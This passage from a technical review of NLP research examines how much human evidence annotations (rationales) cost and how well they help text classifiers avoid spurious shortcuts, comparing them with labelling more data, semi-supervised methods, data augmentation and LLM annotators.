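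On commonsense questions, the kind of explanation also affected accuracy. Explanations of why the right answer was right raised it by 2.2 points from a base of 48.3 percent, while explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points. The second kind is longer, but cutting it to the same maximum length didn't help.

Ross and colleagues found that the effect of rationales on HANS had a correlation of only 0.27 with the effect on the edited pairs, across all their models and training-set sizes. A method that weakens reliance on word overlap may therefore do little about other shortcuts, and a gain on one challenge set is weak evidence that a classifier will resist the shortcut a developer is worried about.

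## What evidence annotation costs and what else the effort could buy

Marking evidence takes longer than choosing a label, and annotators could use the extra time for other work, such as labelling more texts. The value of marked evidence therefore depends on how much time it adds and what else annotators could achieve in that time.

### Time per text

Zaidan and colleagues timed two of the researchers and two paid students as they annotated film reviews. Each person labelled 50 reviews, marked rationales in another 50 whose labels they already knew, and did both on a further 50. The times are in minutes per kilobyte of text, and a review is about four kilobytes long.

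| Annotator | Label only | Rationales only, label known | Both | Both, relative to label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.6 times |
| Student B | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 4.5 times |
| Researcher A | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 1.9 times |
| Researcher B | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 2.4 times |

For three of the four annotators, marking rationales roughly doubled the time they needed. Student B was the exception because they took only 28 seconds to label a review but then marked about ten passages in each.

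Zaidan and colleagues argue that the overhead is modest because annotators have to find some evidence anyway to choose a label. The timings support this, since all four annotators were faster when they labelled and marked evidence in one pass than when they did the two separately. Marking evidence therefore takes longer if the dataset is already labelled. For student A, it added 0.15 minutes per kilobyte when done during labelling and took 0.40 when the reviews already had labels.

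Zaidan and colleagues consider film reviews close to a worst case for the time that highlighting adds, because each label comes with eight or nine highlights. In a task such as naming the relation between two people in a sentence, there would be less to highlight and the label itself would take longer to choose.

Later studies mostly agree with the factor of two. A survey by Herrewijnen and colleagues reports that highlighting at most doubles annotation time for tasks like sentiment and topic classification, and that annotators get faster with practice. Joshi and colleagues timed crowd workers on 200 film-review sentences. Labelling took 141 seconds per sentence, marking the evidence for a known label took 110, and doing both took 263, or 1.9 times as long as labelling, so combining the jobs saved no time. These times are suspiciously long for single sentences, given that Zaidan and colleagues'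 students labelled whole reviews in about a minute or less. They may include pauses or time spent reading the instructions, so the ratio is probably more informative than the times themselves.

### Pay, expertise and checking

DeYoung and colleagues paid for exhaustive marks on three kinds of text:

| Texts | Annotators | Minutes per text | Pay per text and annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Fluent English speakers | 5 | $0.71 (at $8.50 an hour) |
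| Passages for BoolQ questions | Crowd workers | 21 | $1.50 |
| Clinical trial reports | Medical professionals | 31 | About $13 |

The BoolQ rate works out to $4.29 an hour, which DeYoung and colleagues say was unintended because the work took longer than they had expected. They collected three sets of marks for each BoolQ passage. Only one expert marked each trial report, which saved money but left no way to measure agreement between annotators. At $13 each, marking 1,000 trial reports would cost $13,000.

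Some recent projects pay much more. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) reports a rate of £22.59 an hour for seven annotators, who wrote explanations instead of highlighting text. At that rate, five minutes on a film review would cost £1.88. Each annotator also spent 80 minutes on practice tasks, which two of the researchers marked and returned.

Long documents are expensive to annotate even when annotators are not paid specialist rates. *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (2023) describes a system that suggests passages from judges' sentencing remarks, so that a person only has to check them. Checking took 102 seconds on average, regardless of the document's length. Annotation by hand took longer for longer documents, and about ten times as long as checking once a document reached 4,000 words, which implies at least 17 minutes.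 But a person who only checks suggestions is unlikely to notice evidence that the system missed. If the system relies on a shortcut, its suggestions could also introduce that shortcut into the gold rationales.

Checking the marks adds to the cost of annotation. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, had crowd workers mark 855 film reviews, which took an average of 184 seconds each. The researchers rejected the marks on 10.6 percent of the negative reviews and 7.6 percent of the positive ones, and sent these back until they were all satisfied. They worried, among other things, that workers would mark irrelevant words to earn more. A flat fee per text would remove that incentive, but it would reward workers for stopping early.

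Paying annotators to mark evidence can also improve their labels. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that people make fewer classification mistakes when they have to justify their answers, and that odd rationales help identify careless work.

### Why gold rationales are scarce

A gold rationale justifies one label for one text, so it is hard to reuse. Marks that explain why a beer review is positive about the smell are useless for predicting the same review's appearance rating. They can't be reused on a translation either, because the words and their positions change. The survey by Herrewijnen and colleagues lists 43 datasets with human rationales. Sixteen are for sentiment, and seven of those use reviews from the film database IMDb. Researchers have therefore paid several times to annotate similar text, while most tasks have no gold rationales.

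Ordinary work seldom produces rationales. A moderator who removes a post has to record the decision, but rarely the words that prompted it. Kamp and colleagues distinguish rationales that people add to already labeled texts from those that researchers repurpose from another task's token labels. AURC-8, for example, already had labels for the words that make up an argument. Repurposing takes little extra work, but it is possible only where somebody has already labeled individual words for another purpose.

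Datasets often get rationales long after their labels, or never. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) uses 954 biology abstracts labelled by the hypothesis they address. The labels date from 2022, but the rationales came two years later and cover only 750 abstracts. *LIME-LLM* (2026) used a language model to produce rationales for two common sentence datasets that had none. Cost still limited one of the datasets to about 6,000 sentences, though the models the paper tried date from 2024 or earlier and are a poor guide to current prices.

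### What the same hours buy

Suppose labelling a text takes one minute, labelling it and marking the evidence takes two, and texts are plentiful. In 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, an annotator can label 2,000 texts, label and mark 1,000, or do a mixture, such as 1,000 texts with labels only and another 500 with both. At $8.50 an hour, each option costs about $283 before any checking.

At these annotation speeds, marking is worthwhile if one marked text improves the classifier more than two unmarked ones. The break-even point depends on the annotator. The same hours would yield 1,250 marked texts at student A's ratio of 1.6, but only 444 at student B's ratio of 4.5. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite claims that one explanation can be worth 20 or 100 labels, but each claim comes from a single study.

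In *Combining Unsupervised Pre-training and Annotator Rationales to Improve Low-shot Text Classification*, Melamud, Bornea and Barker (2019) provide some of the best evidence that marks help when labels are few. They trained BERT on film reviews and on aviation safety reports, for which the task was to tell whether an incident was caused by the crew's proficiency or the physical environment. Their model runs BERT on each sentence separately and takes a weighted average of the results. A token head learns to predict the marks, and its probabilities determine the weights, so the predicted class depends partly on the predicted marks.

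The table uses figures from three studies to compare marked texts with about twice as many unmarked ones. Pruthi and colleagues' results come from their comparison of a token head with attention supervision.

| Study and model | Marked texts | Accuracy | Unmarked texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaidan and colleagues, linear classifier, film reviews | 800 | 89.3% | 1,600 | 88.5% |
| Pruthi and colleagues, BERT with a token head, film reviews | 600 | 75.2% | 1,200 | 81.1% |
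| Pruthi and colleagues, BERT with attention supervision, film reviews | 600 | 81.5% | 1,200 | 81.1% |
| Melamud and colleagues, BERT, film reviews | 200 | 90.9% | 400 | 86.2% |
| Melamud and colleagues, BERT, aviation reports | 200 | 78.3% | 380 | 72.8% |

Marking evidence was clearly more useful than collecting more labels in Melamud and colleagues' experiments, which averaged 30 training runs for each training-set size. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, collecting more labels would have worked much better than adding the token head. The dependence on predicted marks doesn't fully explain the difference, because Melamud and colleagues also tried a plain token head, and it too improved accuracy on their development data. Splitting the reviews into sentences may have mattered more, since BERT then reads the evidence in short pieces. Melamud and colleagues' BERT was also far more accurate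 than Pruthi and colleagues' when neither used marks.

The advantage shrinks if marking is slow. Melamud and colleagues' BERT reached 81.6 percent with 60 marked film reviews and 83.8 percent with 200 unmarked ones. If marking a review takes more than about three times as long as labelling it, labelling alone is therefore a better use of the annotator's time. On the aviation reports, an older kind of network did better than BERT but benefited less from marking. It reached 82.8 percent with 200 marked reports and 81.1 percent with 380 unmarked ones.

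With only 20 reviews, BERT barely learned anything, and marks made no difference. Melamud and colleagues did much better with a simple method that gives a word more weight if its vector resembles those of the marked phrases. It reached 75.9 percent with 20 marked reviews, compared with 62.5 percent for the same classifier without marks. They also point out that sometimes there are no more texts to label. For example, a new email tag may fit only a few messages so far, and marking those is the only way to give the classifier more information.

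Annotators don't need to mark evidence in every text. In Zaidan and colleagues' experiments, training on 800 labelled reviews, half of them with marked evidence, gave 89.2 percent accuracy. At two minutes per marked review and one minute per unmarked review, the annotation takes 1,200 minutes. That is a quarter less time than labelling 1,600 reviews without marking evidence, which gave slightly lower accuracy.

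#### Equal time on tests related to shortcuts

All of these figures are for test texts from the training source, where a shortcut still helps. Joshi and colleagues instead tested on new sources and contrast sets, comparing three uses of the same amount of annotation time. They started with 1,000 labelled sentences. Five more hours would be enough to label 128 new sentences, mark the evidence in 163 existing ones, or label and mark 68 new ones.

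They estimate that on new sources, half an hour of marking did about as well as 24 hours of labelling. But half an hour is enough to mark only 16 sentences, and it would be surprising if 16 marks among 1,000 sentences had much effect. On the contrast sets, accuracy on the edited texts was as follows:

| Extra time | New labels | Marks on existing texts | New labels and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
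| 30 minutes | 82.2% | 83.6% | 81.0% |
| 5 hours | 83.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| 24 hours | 83.5% | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| 48 hours | 86.9% | 84.8% | 88.0% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that marking existing texts suits small budgets and that new labels, with or without marks, suit large ones. That is plausible, since 48 hours is enough to mark 1,556 sentences and only 1,000 were available. But most of the differences between the options are smaller than the variation between runs, which was often four to seven points, so the table doesn't show which option is best.

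### Rationales against more labels on cancer reports

The largest direct comparison is *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The task is to assign a pathology report to one of 69 places in the body where a cancer can start. Metzner and colleagues started with 87,252 labelled training reports and added either 96,679 rationales from those reports or 96,679 more labelled reports. In this comparison, they used each rationale as a separate training text with its report's label, not as token labels. Rationales averaged 14 words, and reports averaged 594.

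They tested a model designed for long medical texts and a version of it with an extra mechanism that weighs both words and phrases. Macro F1 counts rare cancers as much as common ones.

| Training data | Plain model: accuracy | Plain model: macro F1 | Extended model: accuracy | Extended model: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| With 96,679 rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
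| With 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

Training with rationales led the plain model to classify about 70 more of the 22,012 test reports correctly, while training with extra reports led it to classify about 400 more correctly. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more documents if the goal is accuracy. The comparison was less one-sided for the extended model, where the rationales achieved half of the gain in accuracy and more than two thirds of the gain in macro F1.

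Filtering the rationales helped only a little. Removing the 2,503 least sufficient ones raised the plain model's macro F1 from 0.571 to 0.586, but a much stricter filter gave 0.580. This fits Kamp and colleagues' finding that sufficiency poorly predicts which rationales help.

Metzner and colleagues tried a token head in preliminary runs on slightly different data. It left accuracy at 0.881 and lowered macro F1 from 0.547 to 0.525, whereas adding the rationales as separate texts raised the two scores to 0.885 and 0.562. This is discouraging for joint training, but the token labels had a serious flaw. Preprocessing lost the position of each highlight, so the team labeled every occurrence of the highlighted words in the report. About a sixth of the training rationales, and half of those for prostate cancer, were only one or two words long. If a specialist highlighted "prostate" in the diagnosis,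 the token head was also trained to mark it in the patient's history or in the name of a clinic.

Another experiment used the marks to control attention, which gave an accuracy of 0.897 and a macro F1 of 0.573. That is better than the plain model with rationales as separate texts, although the extra attention layer may explain some of the improvement.

#### Why the comparison may favour labels

The rationales came from quality control. Specialists reviewed about a tenth of the reports that an automatic coder had processed with confidence. When they disagreed with the coder's diagnosis, they entered the right one and highlighted the evidence for it. The original training reports are therefore almost all cases that the coder got wrong, a sampling bias that Metzner and colleagues acknowledge. The added reports, like most of the test reports, came from the general pool. Some of their advantage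 may come from being ordinary cases, which the training set lacked, rather than from being whole reports.

Collecting equal numbers of rationales and newly labelled reports also doesn't take equal time. Metzner and colleagues give no annotation times, but a specialist who has just read a report and corrected its diagnosis can probably highlight 14 words in a few seconds, whereas labelling a new report requires reading it first. If highlighting took a fifth as long as labelling a new report, 96,679 rationales would take as much time as about 19,000 new reports, and they didn't test how much 19,000 more reports would have helped.

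Most importantly, the study measured accuracy, not reliance on shortcuts. In a side experiment, Metzner and colleagues deleted the rationales from the training reports. The plain model's accuracy fell only from 0.885 to 0.881, and the extended model's stayed at 0.900. The rest of a report evidently contains enough information to predict the label. It might repeat the diagnosis in other words or contain cues such as the name of a specialist department. Training on extra reports would strengthen the model's reliance on either kind of cue, and accuracy on similar reports can't show which kind it uses.

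### Paying for texts in which the shortcut fails

More labels from the same source can't separate a shortcut from evidence that always agrees with it, but the 2,000 minutes could also go towards texts in which the two disagree. In the two-feature model, the shortcut's weight stopped growing once the shortcut was wrong in one review out of ten. If a developer can find such reviews, for instance on another site, including 200 of them among 2,000 might weaken the shortcut more than 1,000 sets of marks would. These reviews would need only ordinary labels.

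If no such texts exist, people can write them. In counterfactual rewriting, an annotator changes a text just enough to flip its label. "Critics were lukewarm, and the film is dull" might become "Critics were lukewarm, and the film is gripping". The reported opinion then appears once with each label, so it doesn't predict the label within this pair. Marking evidence leaves the correlation between the reported opinion and the labels intact.

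Rewriting is expensive, however. Lu and colleagues cite a project by Kaushik and colleagues that spent over $10,000 on rewriting 2,500 texts, or more than $4 each. At DeYoung and colleagues' rate for film reviews, the same money would pay for about 14,000 sets of exhaustive marks, not counting the cost of checking them. The difference in time is much smaller. Rewriting a review takes 300 seconds, and marking one takes 184. Four dollars for five minutes' work would be $48 an hour, so the total presumably includes rejected work, fees and other costs besides the workers' pay.

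Lu and colleagues say that their method is almost 28 times as efficient as rewriting, but this compares marking 100 reviews with rewriting 1,707. Marking a single review is only 1.6 times as fast as rewriting it. The rest of the advantage depends on whether 100 marked reviews can replace 1,707 rewritten ones. They did in Lu and colleagues' tests, after a program had used the marks to generate extra training texts.

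Like marking, rewriting depends on the annotator leaving the shortcut alone. Someone who turns a negative review into a positive one may well also change "lukewarm" to "enthusiastic" to keep the review consistent. The shortcut then agrees with the label in both versions, so the extra text doesn't weaken it.

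## Training with few human rationales

Most datasets have far more labelled texts than marked ones. A developer might have 25,000 labelled film reviews but only enough money to mark the evidence in 1,000 of them. The developer can train on both sets in several ways, which differ in what the classifier can learn from the unmarked reviews.

### Marks on one review in twenty

In *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (2020), Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues trained a classify-then-extract model on about 26,000 film reviews, 1,200 of which had human-marked evidence. Li and colleagues later compared this model with AT-BMC.

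Classifying before extracting evidence suits datasets where few reviews have human marks. A supervised pipeline that extracts first needs marks to train both of its parts, so it would have to discard the 95 percent of reviews without them. A model that classifies first, such as AT-BMC, can learn from every review.

The extra class labels improved extraction. An extractor trained only on the marked reviews had a token F1 of 42.6. Training it together with the classifier raised this to 45.4, and giving the extractor the predicted class raised it to 46.3. On a second task, detecting propaganda in news sentences, joint training raised token F1 from 39.1 to 41.5. With fewer than 100 marked film reviews, supervised attention worked better than the joint model because it adds no new parameters to train, but above about 100 the joint model was ahead.

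The marks did little to improve classification. Adding them raised accuracy on film reviews from 93.1 to 93.3 percent but lowered classification F1 on propaganda from 65.8 to 64.1. Pruthi and colleagues wanted evidence that a reader could check quickly, and they didn't test for shortcuts. They do give an example of a shortcut, the word "horror", which predicts a negative review because horror films tend to get lower ratings, though no expert would mark it as a reason. Their training does little to stop the classifier from using the word, since 19 out of 20 reviews contribute only a class loss.

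### Why the second phase brings shortcuts back

The usual semi-supervised method trains a model on the marked texts first and then on the rest as an ordinary selector-predictor model. Yue and colleagues point out that this second phase can undo the benefit of the first, because its loss has no term for human marks.

Suppose after the first phase the selector picks "disappointing and overlong film", and the predictor gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 from those words. If the selector adds "received a lukewarm response", the probability rises to 0.97. In the first phase, the token loss would penalise this addition. In the second, the class loss falls from 0.11 to 0.03, and only the penalties on length and shape could discourage the addition.

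The length penalty may encourage the selector to pick tokens outside the human rationale. Yue and colleagues penalize selecting either more or less than a target share of the text, and they set that target slightly above the share that people had marked. For film reviews, the target is 10 percent and annotators marked about 9.4 percent, so in a text of 512 tokens, a selector that picks exactly the human rationale is about three tokens short.

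### Finding shortcuts by comparing selections with marks

Yue and colleagues' own method, Shortcuts-fused Selective Rationalization (SSR), uses the marked texts to find out what a selector picks when it has no marks to learn from. It works as follows:

1. Train a selector and predictor on the unmarked texts, using class labels only.
2. Run this selector on the marked texts.
3. Find every run of three or more consecutive tokens that the selector chose and the annotator did not, and call it a shortcut. In the example, this gives "received a lukewarm response on review sites".
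4. Train a new model on the marked texts with the joint loss. Add a loss that is lowest when the predictor, given only a shortcut run, assigns the same probability to every class.
5. Train the same model on the unmarked texts, using class labels only. The two phases share their encoder and output layers, so what the predictor learned about shortcuts can carry over.
6. Optionally, copy marked texts with the shortcut runs replaced by other words, and add the copies to the training data.

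With *N* classes and *z* for the shortcut run, the loss added in step 4 is:

uniform loss = Σ (1/N) · log[ (1/N) / q(class | z) ]

The sum runs over the classes. With two classes, the loss is 0.83 if the predictor gives "negative" a probability of 0.95, 0.02 if it gives 0.60, and zero if it gives 0.50.

In the two-feature model, an input that contains only the shortcut has log-odds of *b* · *s*, so the uniform loss is lowest when *b* is zero. Unlike a token loss, it therefore acts on the classifier itself. The uniform loss constrains BERT less than a linear model, however, because BERT could assign equal probabilities to the classes when given the phrase alone and still use the phrase in a full review.

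The replacement words in step 6 can be random tokens from the training data, or tokens of similar meaning from the most similar marked text. Random tokens weaken the link between the phrase and the label, but tokens of similar meaning may keep the same shortcut in a different form, for example if "cool" replaces "lukewarm".

Nobody knows where the shortcuts are in the unmarked texts, so Yue and colleagues built a second version of SSR. An extra network learns from the marked texts to take a whole text and predict the vector that represents its shortcut. It then predicts these vectors for the unmarked texts, and training makes the predictor favor no class when given them, too. The table calls this the virtual version and the first one the uniform version.

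#### Results on five datasets

Each cell gives the F1 for classification, followed by token F1 against the human marks.

| Model | Texts marked | Film reviews | MultiRC | BoolQ | Clinical trials | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 87.0 / 28.1 | 57.7 / 23.9 | 62.0 / 19.7 | 46.2 / 8.9 | 71.3 / 25.4 |
| Plain, two phases | 25% | 89.8 / 30.4 | 63.3 / 55.4 | 57.3 / 43.0 | 46.1 / 25.1 | 82.6 / 40.7 |
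| SSR, uniform | 25% | 94.3 / 33.2 | 62.8 / 56.2 | 60.8 / 47.6 | 46.8 / 26.8 | 86.8 / 46.6 |
| SSR, virtual | 25% | 90.0 / 34.6 | 64.2 / 57.0 | 58.2 / 43.8 | 50.4 / 31.3 | 87.1 / 47.0 |
| SSR, uniform, with both kinds of replacement | 25% | 94.5 / 35.1 | 65.3 / 40.3 | 60.4 / 49.2 | 47.6 / 35.2 | 88.3 / 48.8 |
| Plain | All | 93.6 / 38.2 | 63.8 / 59.4 | 61.5 / 51.3 | 52.3 / 16.5 | 83.6 / 68.9 |
| AT-BMC | All | 92.9 / 40.2 | 65.8 / 61.1 | 62.1 / 52.1 | 49.5 / 18.6 | 82.3 / 71.1 |

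With a quarter of the texts marked, the uniform version classified better than the plain two-phase model on four of the five datasets. On FEVER, it beat the plain model trained on all the marks by 3.2 points, although its token F1 was 22 points lower. So the improvement in classification can't come from matching the annotators more closely. On BoolQ, marks didn't help classification. The plain model scored 62.0 without marks, and only AT-BMC did better, by 0.1.

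The film-review results are less reliable than they look. The test set has about 200 reviews, so one review changes the score by about half a point. The uniform version scored 94.3 without replacements, 90.7 with either random words or similar words, and 94.5 with a mixture of the two. It's hard to see why each kind of replacement would lower the score but a mixture would not. The reported variation between runs, at most 0.3 points, probably understates the noise.

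Replacements also lowered token F1 on MultiRC from 56.2 to 40.3. Yue and colleagues suggest that the new texts repeat too much of the originals. They also found that performance on MultiRC improved only until about 15 percent of the texts had marked evidence, then got worse.

Some of the gain depends on the selector and predictor sharing an encoder. With separate encoders, the uniform version's classification score fell by 1.2 to 6.0 points, which put it below the plain two-phase model on four of the five datasets.

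Yue and colleagues compare SSR with the plain model trained on all the marks to show what the uniform loss adds, but the plain model had four times as many marks as SSR. Their experiment with AT-BMC on fully marked film reviews isolates the effect of the loss better. Adding the uniform loss raised AT-BMC's classification score from 92.9 to 94.7, a difference of about four reviews, and its token F1 from 40.2 to 43.2.

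#### A test on short reviews

Yue and colleagues also took models trained on film reviews and tested them on IMDb, which has similar reviews, and on SST-2, which has single sentences by professional critics. The table gives classification F1. Every model except the first was trained with human-marked evidence for a quarter of the training texts.

| Model | IMDb | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no marks | 85.3 | 45.3 |
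| Plain, two phases | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| Joint model by Pruthi and colleagues | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| SSR, uniform | 90.3 | 79.4 |
| SSR, virtual | 89.9 | 79.9 |
| SSR, uniform, with similar-word replacement | 90.7 | 82.4 |
| SSR, virtual, with similar-word replacement | 90.3 | 83.5 |

Most of the improvement on SST-2 comes from the marks themselves, and SSR adds another 4 to 8 points. The same replacements add only 0.5 points to the plain two-phase model.

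Yue and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of shortcuts. This is possible, but SST-2 texts are also shorter than the training reviews. A selector that has learned to keep a tenth of a long review may keep only two or three words of a sentence, which alone could explain why the model trained without marks did so badly. A test with a planted cue would be more convincing.

### When unmarked evidence counts as a shortcut

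SSR assumes that any text the selector picked and the annotator did not mark is a shortcut. But annotators often leave valid evidence unmarked, such as "wonderfully presented story" in the review that Li and colleagues examined. If SSR's selector chose that phrase, step 4 would train the predictor to treat it as meaningless.

Earlier figures allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. Ordinary annotators mark about 58 of a film review's 774 tokens and miss about 90 tokens of evidence. The selector picks a tenth of the text, or 77 tokens. Its token F1 of 28 implies that annotators marked about 19 of these, since 2 × 19 / (77 + 58) = 0.28. The other 58 selected tokens could be shortcuts.

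The selector picked 19 of the 58 marked tokens, or about a third. If it picks the evidence that annotators missed at the same rate, it picks about 30 of those 90 tokens, and half of the supposed shortcut tokens are real evidence. The true share may be lower because annotators probably marked the most predictive phrases first. If the selector picked unmarked tokens at random, the share would be about one in eight.

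The three-token rule doesn't solve this problem, because evidence usually comes in phrases. It also makes SSR miss shortcuts shorter than three tokens. The commas and full stops that Chang and colleagues planted at the start of sentences wouldn't form a run by themselves, nor would a single word such as "horror" or the name of a group. SSR also can't find a shortcut that annotators marked.

If a flagged run is real evidence, replacing it with random words does little harm as long as the marked evidence still supports the label. The uniform loss is riskier because it trains the predictor to treat those words as meaningless. Yue and colleagues gave this loss a weight of only 0.1, which may be why SSR's accuracy doesn't seem to suffer. A developer could have someone read the flagged runs before training and remove the ones that are valid reasons, which would take much less time than marking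 whole reviews again.

### When class labels are scarce too

SSR needs a class label for every text. *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization* (Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee, 2021) assumes only 100 labelled and marked texts per class, plus many with neither labels nor marks. It uses self-training, in which a model generates its own training labels.

A "teacher" model, BERT with a class head and a token head, first trains on the labelled texts. It then predicts a class and a mask for each unlabelled text. A "student" with the same design trains on these predictions, giving more weight to those with higher teacher confidence. The student's parameters replace the teacher's, the teacher trains on the real labels again, and the cycle repeats.

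The student has three further losses. The first trains it to predict the teacher's class from the teacher's rationale alone, the second trains it to be as uncertain as possible when the rationale is missing, and the third favours short, unbroken rationales. The second is the most relevant to shortcuts because it discourages the student from using text outside the rationale. However, it has the same weakness as SSR's uniform loss, on a larger scale, because it treats everything outside the rationale as meaningless.

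The table shows classification F1:

| Training | Film reviews | e-SNLI | FEVER | BoolQ | Clinical trials | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per class, labels only | 82 | 59 | 69 | 52 | 41 | 61 |
| 100 per class, labels and marks | 82 | 61 | 70 | 56 | 41 | 62 |
| The same, with self-training | 86 | 67 | 74 | 61 | 43 | 66 |
| All class labels, no marks | 91 | 90 | 91 | 62 | 53 | 77 |

Marks alone added about one point on average, and self-training added four more. Token F1 rose from 15 to 51 on FEVER but fell from 30 to 19 on clinical trials. Bhat and colleagues didn't compare their method with self-training on class labels alone, so the marks may have contributed little to the extra four points.

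Self-training can also reinforce a shortcut. If the teacher marks "lukewarm" as evidence in unlabelled reviews, the student learns from those marks as if people had made them. Weighting by confidence doesn't help, because a model can be very confident about a shortcut. Training on the human marks in every cycle should limit the damage. Even so, the extracted rationales began to drift after about 10 cycles on most datasets, while classification accuracy kept improving for 12 to 15. Bhat and colleagues therefore recommend using the loss on held-out rationales to decide when to stop.

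### Ranking the evidence above the rest

Another option is to learn more from each mark. Wang, Sharma and Bilgic (2022), in *Ranking-Constrained Learning with Rationales for Text Classification*, extended the idea behind Zaidan and colleagues' contrast examples. For each marked text, they made one copy without the sentences that contain evidence and another with only those sentences. They then trained BERT to favour the correct class more strongly on both the full text and the evidence-only copy than on the copy without evidence.

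The second comparison acts directly on a shortcut. In the two-feature model, the evidence alone has log-odds of *a* and the rest of the text has log-odds of *b*, so the total loss is:

(1 − λ₁ − λ₂) · log(1 + exp(−(a + b))) + λ₁ · log(1 + exp(−a)) + λ₂ · log(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The first term pushes *b* up and the last pulls it down. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.25, *a* keeps growing but *b* levels off at about 0.35, half the natural logarithm of 0.5 / 0.25. If λ₂ is 0.5 and λ₁ is 0, *b* stays at 0. The method works only if the shortcut and the evidence are in different sentences. In "Critics were lukewarm, and the film is dull and overlong", the two halves get the same treatment in both copies.

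Wang and colleagues reached 80 percent accuracy on film reviews with 23 marked reviews. BERT needed 73 unmarked reviews to do the same, and the best earlier method that used marks needed 63 reviews. Even if marking doubles the annotation time, 23 marked reviews take only as long to annotate as 46 unmarked ones. But Wang and colleagues tuned λ₁ and λ₂ on held-out texts from the training source, which has the same drawback as Zaidan and colleagues' choice of margin.

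### Varying the text around the marks

Lu and colleagues used the marks to create new training texts. They made seven copies of each of 50 marked film reviews. In each copy, they replaced 5 percent of the unmarked words with words suggested by a language model and kept the label. If "Soylent Green is a wild movie that I enjoyed very much" becomes "Gang Orange is a wild movie that I enjoyed very much", the film's title is no longer a reliable sign of a positive review.

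They compared this with duplicating the reviews and with replacing words anywhere in the text, including the marked words. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. All the test texts except the tweets are reviews.

| Training texts | Same source | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews | 88.6 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 89.6 |
| 50, and 350 exact copies | 86.7 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 89.6 | 89.2 |
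| 50, and 350 copies with any words replaced | 89.7 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 91.9 | 89.7 |
| 50, and 350 copies with unmarked words replaced | 90.2 | 80.5 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 90.1 |
| 1,707 labelled reviews | 93.2 | 71.2 | 80.2 | 93.7 | 90.3 |

Training on 1,707 reviews gave the best accuracy on data from the same source and the worst on tweets. This fits the idea that more data from one source makes a classifier rely more on patterns peculiar to that source.

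Replacing only unmarked words raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.4 points over replacing words anywhere. The gain is modest, and on SST-2, where it was largest, accuracy varied by up to six points between runs. The two methods also produce very similar texts. Annotators marked about six phrases per review, each at most three words long, so replacing words anywhere would rarely change a marked phrase.

A language model suggests words that fit the context, which limits what a classifier can learn from the copies. The model can easily replace one title with another, but it tends to replace "lukewarm" with a near-synonym, which leaves the shortcut in place, as SSR's similar words can.

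#### Correcting the classifier's own rationales

In a second step, Lu and colleagues used an attribution method to find the phrases that mattered most to the trained classifier, and had people check them. For each phrase that wasn't a good reason, they made copies of the review with that phrase replaced. For each good reason the classifier had not used, they added the sentence containing it as a separate training text. This step replaces words the classifier relies on, whereas the first step chooses words at random.

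With 100 marked reviews and 700 generated texts, accuracy was 82.4 percent on SST-2 and 80.3 percent on tweets. Adding 50 more labelled reviews instead of the generated texts gave 80.5 and 78.6 percent. Correcting only the bad reasons gave the highest accuracy on tweets, 82.4 percent, but on the other test sets it did slightly worse than making both corrections.

The share of the classifier's sensitivity that fell on unmarked words dropped from 57 to 43 percent. This drop is more direct evidence than accuracy that the classifier changed which words it uses. However, Lu and colleagues measured the share with the same attribution method that had guided the corrections, and the corrected classifier had also trained on twice as many original reviews.

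### Language models as annotators

If people can mark only a few texts, a large language model could mark the rest. To choose a model for this, *LIME-LLM* first compared the highlights of four models with the human ones on HateXplain. It chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet but doesn't report the scores. For two datasets without rationales, it compared the highlights with 30 texts that people had marked. In CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the rationale is the part that contains the error.

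| Model | Token F1, SST-2 | Token F1, CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The best score on SST-2, 0.69, is not far below the 0.80 that human annotators averaged on film reviews. It may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best of seven prompts using these same examples. Precision was 0.58 and recall 0.77, so the model marked too much text more often than too little. Human annotators usually make the opposite error. Marking too much makes the rationale more likely to include a shortcut. Current models would probably do better.

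#### Agreement, errors and cost

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on three tasks: marking errors in texts generated from data, errors in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles. These tasks require a skill similar to marking rationales, although the marked spans are the findings themselves rather than reasons for a class label.

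The models agreed only moderately with people. On propaganda, the best model scored 0.16 on a measure where expert annotators had reached 0.31 with each other. When the researchers checked samples by hand, they judged 49.5 percent of the models' marks and 45.3 percent of the crowd workers' marks fully correct. Even the models' correct marks overlapped with the human marks by only 24 percent, or 51 percent if the type of error didn't have to match, so comparing a model with one set of human marks can understate how good its marks are.

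Marking 1,000 generated texts cost about $500 with crowd workers, $10.50 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $3.60 with o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model. Detailed guidelines improved the models' marks, while examples helped one model and hurt another. Kasner and colleagues recommend checking a sample of a model's marks against expert marks before relying on the model for a new task.

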